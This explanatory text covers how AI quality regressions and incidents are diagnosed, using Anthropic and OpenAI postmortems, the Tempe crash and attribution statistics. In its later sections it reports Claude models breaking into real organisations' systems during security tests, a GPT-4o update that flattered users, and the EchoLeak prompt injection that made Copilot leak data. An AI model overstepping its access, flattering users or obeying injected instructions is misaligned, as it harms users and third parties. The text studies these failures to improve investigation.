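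Suppose a bug affects 5% of the traffic and raises the error rate in that slice from 2% to 10%. The overall error rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%, which is inside the limits. The table compares a chart of all the traffic with a chart of the affected slice.

| | All traffic | Affected slice |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded per day | 2,500 | 125 |
| Average errors before the bug | 50 (2%) | 2.5 (2%) |
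| Upper limit | 71 (2.8%) | 7.2 (5.8%) |
| Average errors with the bug | 60 (2.4%) | 12.5 (10%) |
| Days with the bug that exceed the limit | About 1 in 15 | More than 9 in 10 |

The company could also add up errors over a longer period, such as a week. With the bug, the total would average 420 instead of 350, above the weekly upper limit of about 406, but the bug would already have been live for a week.

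Charting slices also has drawbacks. If the company divides its traffic into 20 slices of this size, chance will produce a false alarm on one of them about every thirteen days. The company also has to divide the traffic in a way that isolates the bug. A bug that affects one type of server will barely show on charts that separate users by country.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Why It Matters* calls control charts the only way to distinguish common from special causes. That is too strong, since engineers can also find a special cause by tracing a single bad output, and a chart of the wrong measurement can miss one for weeks.

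A related calculation gives the sample needed to compare two versions of a system. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, each version needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 outputs per version. A rise from 2% to 2.4% takes about 21,000, because the difference appears squared in the denominator. In the affected slice, where the rate rises from 2% to 10%, about 135 are enough.

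These figures assume that graders make no mistakes and that errors are independent. If errors cluster, for instance because one user's whole conversation goes wrong, the true variation is larger than the formula gives and false alarms become more common.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some speculated Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly changed them. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

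The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version, which could take in a million tokens (chunks of text) at once. From August 5, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the affected share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

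About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted in that period. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. On Hacker News, one reader argued that the bugs were much less common than online complaints suggested, and another cited the 30% figure in reply. Both could be right, because a small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users.

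On August 25, Anthropic introduced the second bug by installing a faulty configuration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A setting meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

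The third bug had a longer history. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they installed code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

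The workaround had been hiding a different bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The cause was a systematic fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code into instructions for the chips, but to a user the failures looked like a chatbot's ordinary randomness.

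Anthropic's checks before a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group, but they missed all three bugs. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Symptoms and their rates varied across platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

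Judging by the numbers in the worked example, the first bug would have been hard to detect from an overall error rate. Anthropic published the shares of traffic affected but not the error rates. If misrouting had raised the error rate from 2% to 10% for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have been 2.06%, and distinguishing that from the normal 2% would have taken about 760,000 graded outputs per version. If 16% of requests had been misrouted for a whole day, the overall rate would have been about 3.3%, above the chart's upper limit.

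User reports led Anthropic to the bugs, but at first staff could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. They began investigating in late August as complaints became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. *Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's status page, listed two resolved bugs on September 9 and added another affected model on September 12. The postmortem described three bugs five days later.

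To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automated checks that a piece of code gives the correct result. His point is a good one for the compiler bug, because which tokens in a list are most probable is a matter of fact. A single wrong result therefore proves a fault, without anyone grading thousands of answers. But the test would have had to include the batch sizes at which the shortcut failed.

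### Three product changes in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product, which also affected the Agent SDK and Cowork. The models had not changed, and developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. More effort generally gives better answers, but some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed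 the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session left idle for more than an hour. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but because of a coding mistake, the program deleted it again at every later turn. As Claude lost more of this record, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

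The mistake got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' everyday use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. An experiment that ran only inside the company made it even harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

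The third change was an instruction to write less. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, the company told Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

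A true loss of three percentage points is easy to miss. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks and the next version is equally good, chance alone produces a difference in their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Comparing the two versions task by task would help, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

User reports were decisive, as they were in 2025. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company has since promised that more employees will use the public version and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

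InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic named but don't show how much each contributed. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them.

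### Mistakes and trade-offs

The table gives the dates, models and remedies for all six causes.

| Cause | Dates | Models affected | Remedy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From August 5, 2025; fix released September 4 and complete by September 18 | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing | Coding mistake |
| Corrupted outputs | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Old configuration restored; new test for unexpected characters | Configuration mistake |
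| Wrong token selection | From August 26, 2025; rolled back from September 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Old code restored, then an exact method in place of the shortcut | Coding mistake |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | High effort restored | Trade-off |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Corrected code | Coding mistake |
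| Word limits | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Instruction withdrawn | Trade-off |

Four of the six were therefore mistakes in code or configuration, and two were deliberate trade-offs that Anthropic later judged wrong. Two of the mistakes also involved trade-offs. Anthropic had chosen the top-k shortcut for its speed, and deleting old reasoning even once would have given up some information to save money. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic's real motive for that change was to cut costs rather than delay.

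All six were special causes, because each began with a particular change on a particular date. A special cause need not be a coding mistake. Nothing malfunctioned, for example, when Claude Code ran at medium effort. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 with that setting in February, the same answers would have been the baseline, and neither a control chart nor a comparison with the previous month would have revealed a problem.

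### Reports from OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar accounts of Codex, its coding agent, and the first reached a less definite conclusion. After complaints in the autumn of 2025, a team spent a week testing hypotheses. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software selected tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer. Answers also became less accurate each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, and a growing share of sessions used these summaries.

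That last finding does not fit neatly into either of Deming's categories. The summarising feature had a steady weakness, which is a common cause, but the overall error rate could rise because people used the feature more. In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, the change would be in Pr(x), the mix of inputs, not in what the system gets wrong.

OpenAI's search also missed a bug that Fitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates to a release on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The bug could make programs that Codex started run with different settings from those in the user's own command line. It produced no obvious error messages, and Fitch could reproduce it only in the released version and only on some computer configurations. Fitch reported the cause to OpenAI on January 8, 2026. The bug shows how a search can miss a special cause and end by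 attributing the problem to many small effects, though it does not refute the conclusion that no single large cause existed.

In September 2026, OpenAI corrected several faults that had affected GPT-6 Astra in Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks) written for earlier models were used too often or kept the model from checking its work. An experiment in managing long conversations, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. Some misconfigured servers measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled. The last two faults each affected only some users or traffic, as in the worked example.

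Training can introduce a new fault too, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT also began to mention goblins more often. Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem* reports that mentions rose by 175% and that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. A Nerdy response was therefore nearly 80 times as likely as any other to contribute a mention, and charting the Nerdy responses separately would have revealed the source. The personality's training had rewarded playful metaphors about creatures.

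OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Goblins became more frequent again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The goblins had a special cause in the earlier models, but they were present in GPT-5.5 from its first day, so a control chart that began with its release would have counted them as normal.

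## Finding the cause of a single incident

A control chart can show that an error rate has changed, but it can't explain why one particular output went wrong. For that, investigators use root cause analysis, which engineers developed for factories and aircraft long before machine learning. It starts from the harm and works backwards to factors that somebody could have changed. The steps are roughly these:

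1. Build a timeline from records.
2. Apply a counterfactual test to each event by asking whether the harm would still have happened without it.
3. Draw a fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and its causes branching out below. An AND gate joins causes that all had to be present, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one was enough.
4. Identify contributing factors, such as poor supervision, which made the causes more likely or the harm worse.
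5. Choose corrective actions and check that they would have prevented the harm.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to prevent more of them. It does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's data, which the table condenses.

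| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | No change |
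| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car detects an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car starts to slow gently and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman with her bicycle in the dark from about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop. Although the classifier failed to identify her correctly, the NTSB explains that the software wasted this time because of how Uber had designed the steps after classification. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It had no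 built-in expectation that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Other design choices affected the braking. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it braked. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding set limits on how strongly and how abruptly it slowed down. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

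Several counterfactual tests supported the investigation. Volvo's simulations suggested that its factory-fitted system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This test shows that the later software could have avoided the crash, but not which change was responsible, because Uber had changed several things between the two versions.

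Testing one factor at a time can mislead. Neither the one-second delay nor Uber's braking limits looks decisive alone, but together they made a large difference. According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. Without the delay, but with the limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the delay, but without the limits, it would have hit her at about 36 mph. Without either, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop at the braking rate that police considered possible on that road, so it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed.

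### Why "five whys" falls short

A popular shortcut from Toyota's factories is to ask "why?" about five times in a row. Why did the car hit the woman? The software did not brake. Why not? It did not predict that she would cross. Why not? It discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Why did it discard them? Engineers had designed it that way. Why did nobody object? Uber had no adequate process for assessing such risks.

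Each answer is reasonable, but the chain leaves out the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. A chain that starts with the operator leads to weak supervision and leaves out the software. Neither chain is likely to include Volvo's automatic braking, which had been disabled. The method misses these causes because it follows only one branch of the fault tree, and the crash required failures on several.

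An AND gate also gives a way to estimate risk. Suppose the software failed to brake for one jaywalker in 1,000 (an invented figure) and the operator was looking away a third of the time. If the two failures were independent, both would occur for about one jaywalker in 3,000. But they probably were not. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Operators can therefore become less attentive as the software becomes more reliable.

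The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The counterfactual test does not justify that ranking, since working emergency brakes might have saved the pedestrian just as an attentive operator might have. Deciding which necessary condition is the cause and which is a contributing factor is a judgement about what people were entitled to rely on.

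Uber's corrective actions covered more of the tree than the probable cause did. The company changed the software to keep an object's history, added jaywalking as a possible goal and removed the one-second delay. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away.

### Experiments on a trained model

Most of the design choices involved in the Tempe crash were rules that engineers could find in the code. Investigators can't tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it produced a particular output, so they have to experiment.

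**Logs** record what the system received and did, and in what order. For a language model, they may include its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not reflect how the model reached its output.

**Replaying the input** shows how often the failure recurs. If 300 replays produce no failure, the investigator can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that input is below about 1% (3 divided by the number of replays). A million similar requests could still produce up to about 10,000 failures. The replay must also match the original conditions, because some bugs, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, depend on how the servers group requests.

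**Removing one component at a time**, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's instructions, can show that a component was necessary, but it can miss causes that act together, as the Tempe calculation shows. Testing ten suspected components individually takes ten removals, while testing every pair takes 45 and testing every combination takes more than 1,000.

**Tracing an output to training data** is the hardest. A search may find examples that resemble the bad output and might have caused it, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they did. Researchers can estimate the influence of individual examples mathematically, but the direct test is to retrain the model without them. That is expensive for a large model, and one retraining may not be enough, because even changing the order of the examples can alter the result.

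### Sorting the causes of agent incidents

These experiments need hypotheses to test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for generating them when the incident involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers and email accounts. The framework borrows from "human factors" methods in aviation, which trace accidents from individual mistakes back to organisational decisions. The table applies it to an incident in which an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger after a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read.

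| Category | What it covers | Possible factor in this incident | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The code did not filter out suspicious text | Change logs, system documentation, logs of each component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A web page contained hidden instructions | The user's request, the page's content, the state of each tool |
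| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent treated the page's text as the user's wishes | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. This category is also the most likely to produce explanations that only restate the failure. Saying that an agent misunderstood a web page, for example, explains nothing unless the investigator also finds out what made the misunderstanding likely. The framework allows for this by treating cognitive errors as the last step in a causal chain, preceded by system and contextual factors.

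The paper recommends that every incident report give the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent could use, and settings such as the random seed, which can help reproduce an output. It also recommends that developers keep records that are more sensitive, including complete logs and a history of changes, and show them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself.

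EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to find a cause without such access. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues could identify two causes from public information: the malicious email, a contextual factor, and the lack of effective filtering, a system factor. They could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures might need different remedies, and outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the one that occurred.

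Incident reports to public bodies rarely contain that much information. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare existing schemes and find that even their definitions of an incident differ. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" generally requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. It is also unclear whether the same failure in many copies of a model counts as one incident or many. Other high-risk industries have widely used systems for collecting near misses, but AI does not, so investigators lack a supply of cases in which a safeguard worked.

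The schemes also differ in what they ask about causes. The European Commission's draft template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves firm conclusions to a later report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks from the start whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no agreement on whether a report should support a causal analysis or only flag incidents that deserve one.

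The Commission's approach seems better suited to learned systems, because first explanations often change. The AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. In both cases below, the developer revised its first account, once within days and once after more than a month. Insurers could also demand fuller investigations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

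### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory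 and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that reflect users' approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the scores are

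honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* exceeds one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises *w* to 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

The update passed OpenAI's tests for several reasons. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and people often approve of answers that please them, so this check had the same weakness as the new training signal.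 Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, and later called that decision wrong.

Restoring the old version was a good counterfactual test of the update as a whole, but it removed every change at once, so it could not show how much the user ratings had contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested the explanation directly. The programmer Simon Willison had found the company's first account thin, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. In an outage, though, engineers can often confirm the cause by restoring the single component they suspect.

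The corrective actions did not depend on settling this question. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression.

### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment a partner had built gave them access. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning.

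In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and revised that diagnosis. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their statements. It still named the configuration error as the proximate cause, and believed that nothing would have happened if the partner's environment had been isolated as intended. But it now also blamed the models' conduct, saying they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a fault tree, the open connection and the models' conduct would sit under an AND gate, meaning that both were needed for the incidents to occur.

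Much of the evidence came from editing the record of an incident at a chosen point and rerunning the model from there. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, had kept saying that its surroundings were simulated. At one decision point, researchers inserted signs that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the harmful course in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the harmful course completely, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

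The same experiment gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the target in 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays with more evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. So two incidents that looked alike from outside had different causes, and a remedy for one might not have worked for the other.

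Replays also showed that a single run can be misleading. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

These experiments have weaknesses. The edited records were imperfect copies of the original situation, and the model had often begun to misbehave before the point where the replay began, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

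A search of the training process found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified risky or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated, which was true in training. But these justifications became less common as training went on, so the model did not seem to be learning the habit from those episodes.

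Anthropic had more success with a training comparison. It had left some exercises designed to teach models to respect boundaries out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct. The comparison is good evidence that such training reduces the problem in simulated tests, but it cannot show that the training would have prevented the incident. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to conduct its own investigation.

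### When "expected model error" is an acceptable answer

An investigation can find that nothing in particular went wrong and that the output was one of the errors the system was expected to make. Investigators reach this finding by ruling out other causes, so it is only as reliable as their search for those causes. In the case of the missed melanoma, an investigator should first rule out four other explanations.

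- **Something broke or changed.** The investigator checks the hardware, the software version and the photograph that actually reached the model. If the previous version reliably classifies the same photograph correctly, the update needs investigating.
- **The errors are concentrated.** The investigator tests similar photographs. If the model misses 40% of pale melanomas, the overall error rate of 6% does not explain this miss, and the maker has a specific weakness to correct.
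- **The error was avoidable with the same information.** If dermatologists or other models regularly recognise the tumour in that photograph, the miss was not irreducible. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind when it gave other Claude models the situation in which Mythos 5 had committed itself to a harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while the others did so in more than half.
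- **A safeguard was missing or failed.** If the maker expected misses, the investigator asks what was supposed to catch them, such as a second reading by a doctor.

If a product fails the third check, calling its error "expected" can only mean that the error was known in advance, not that it was unavoidable. The failure does not prove that the product is defective, because the maker may have had good reasons to sell a system less accurate than the best available.

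The fourth check matters even when the model's error was to be expected. The NTSB accepted that classifying objects is difficult and that any automated driving system under development would make mistakes, and it concluded that Uber therefore had to plan for those mistakes. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. Expected model error could explain why the software classified the woman as a bicycle, but not why the car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

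Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace the causes. The NTSB looked beyond the software and the operator to Uber's safety culture and the state's oversight. Such factors can matter for many future accidents, but the counterfactual test becomes weaker with each step back, because engineers can rerun a crash with different software but not with a different safety culture. Investigators can sensibly stop when identifying the next factor would not change what anyone should do.

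Few organisations can investigate every error this thoroughly. A classifier with a 6% error rate that classifies 10,000 photographs a year will get 600 wrong. Its maker could investigate the most harmful errors and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the most harmful errors alone may not reveal a pattern among all the errors.

If the search ends without an answer, the accurate finding is "cause not found", which leaves the case open to new evidence. An investigator also needs positive evidence to write "expected model error": an error rate for that kind of input, measured before the incident, and replays that fail at about that rate.

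## From a raised error rate to one harmful output

Suppose an investigation does find a flaw. Engineers show that a software update raised the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice from 2 to 5 in every 10,000 answers. A user who received such advice after the update sues the company. The update certainly harmed some users, but this user might have received the same answer without it, because the chatbot sometimes gave dangerous advice before the update.

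### The attributable fraction

Let r₀ be the baseline rate and r₁ the rate with the flaw. In a million answers, the updated chatbot gives 500 dangerous ones, and without the update it would have given 200. The update therefore accounts for 300 of the 500, or 60%. In general,

attributable fraction = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If the rate had risen only from 2 to 3, the update would account for 100 dangerous answers out of 300, or 33%.

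Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. If nothing sets this user apart from the other 499, the probability that the update caused the harm equals the attributable fraction. For that to exceed 50%, r₁ − r₀ must be more than half of r₁, so r₁ must be more than twice r₀. Lawyers call this the doubling-of-risk test, and epidemiologists call the ratio r₁/r₀ the relative risk.

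The calculation assumes that the flaw is the only reason the two rates differ. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) gives a hypothetical study in which drinkers get the lung disease emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers. The difference disappears once the researchers separate smokers from non-smokers, because the drinkers were more likely to smoke. Similarly, if the company gave the update first to hospitals, whose staff ask harder medical questions, the rate of dangerous answers could double even if the update had no flaw.

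It also assumes that the user's case is typical. Suppose the rise from 2 to 3 comes entirely from one eighth of the traffic, where the rate went from 2 to 10. The fraction is then 80% for users in that eighth and zero for everyone else, so the overall figure of 33% is correct as an average but doesn't apply to any individual user.

### The probability of necessity

A third assumption is that the flaw never prevents a harmful output. To show what happens without it, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, start from the probability of necessity (PN), a measure that Judea Pearl had defined earlier. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the flaw, given that both the flaw and the harm did occur. If the rates are comparable, it lies within these bounds:

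max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

The attributable fraction, here 60%, is a lower bound on the share of dangerous answers that the update caused. The true share can be higher because rates reflect only the net change. If the update prevented 100 of the old 200 dangerous answers and caused 400 new ones, the total would still be 500, but the update would have caused 80% of them. If it prevented all 200, it would have caused all 500.

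When the rate rises from 2 to 3, the probability of necessity can therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%. A rate that more than doubles shows that the flaw was probably the cause, but a smaller rise does not show that it probably wasn't. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, makes the same point about relative risks below 2.

Dividing the cases into groups can tighten the bounds. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) uses an example in which exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in another. If each group has 100 members, harms fall from 90 to 50, and the overall rates give a lower bound of zero. But the first group had 30 more harms than it would have had without the exposure, so the exposure caused at least 30 of the 50, or 60%. A company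 therefore can't prove that an update didn't cause a harm by showing that the update made its product safer overall.

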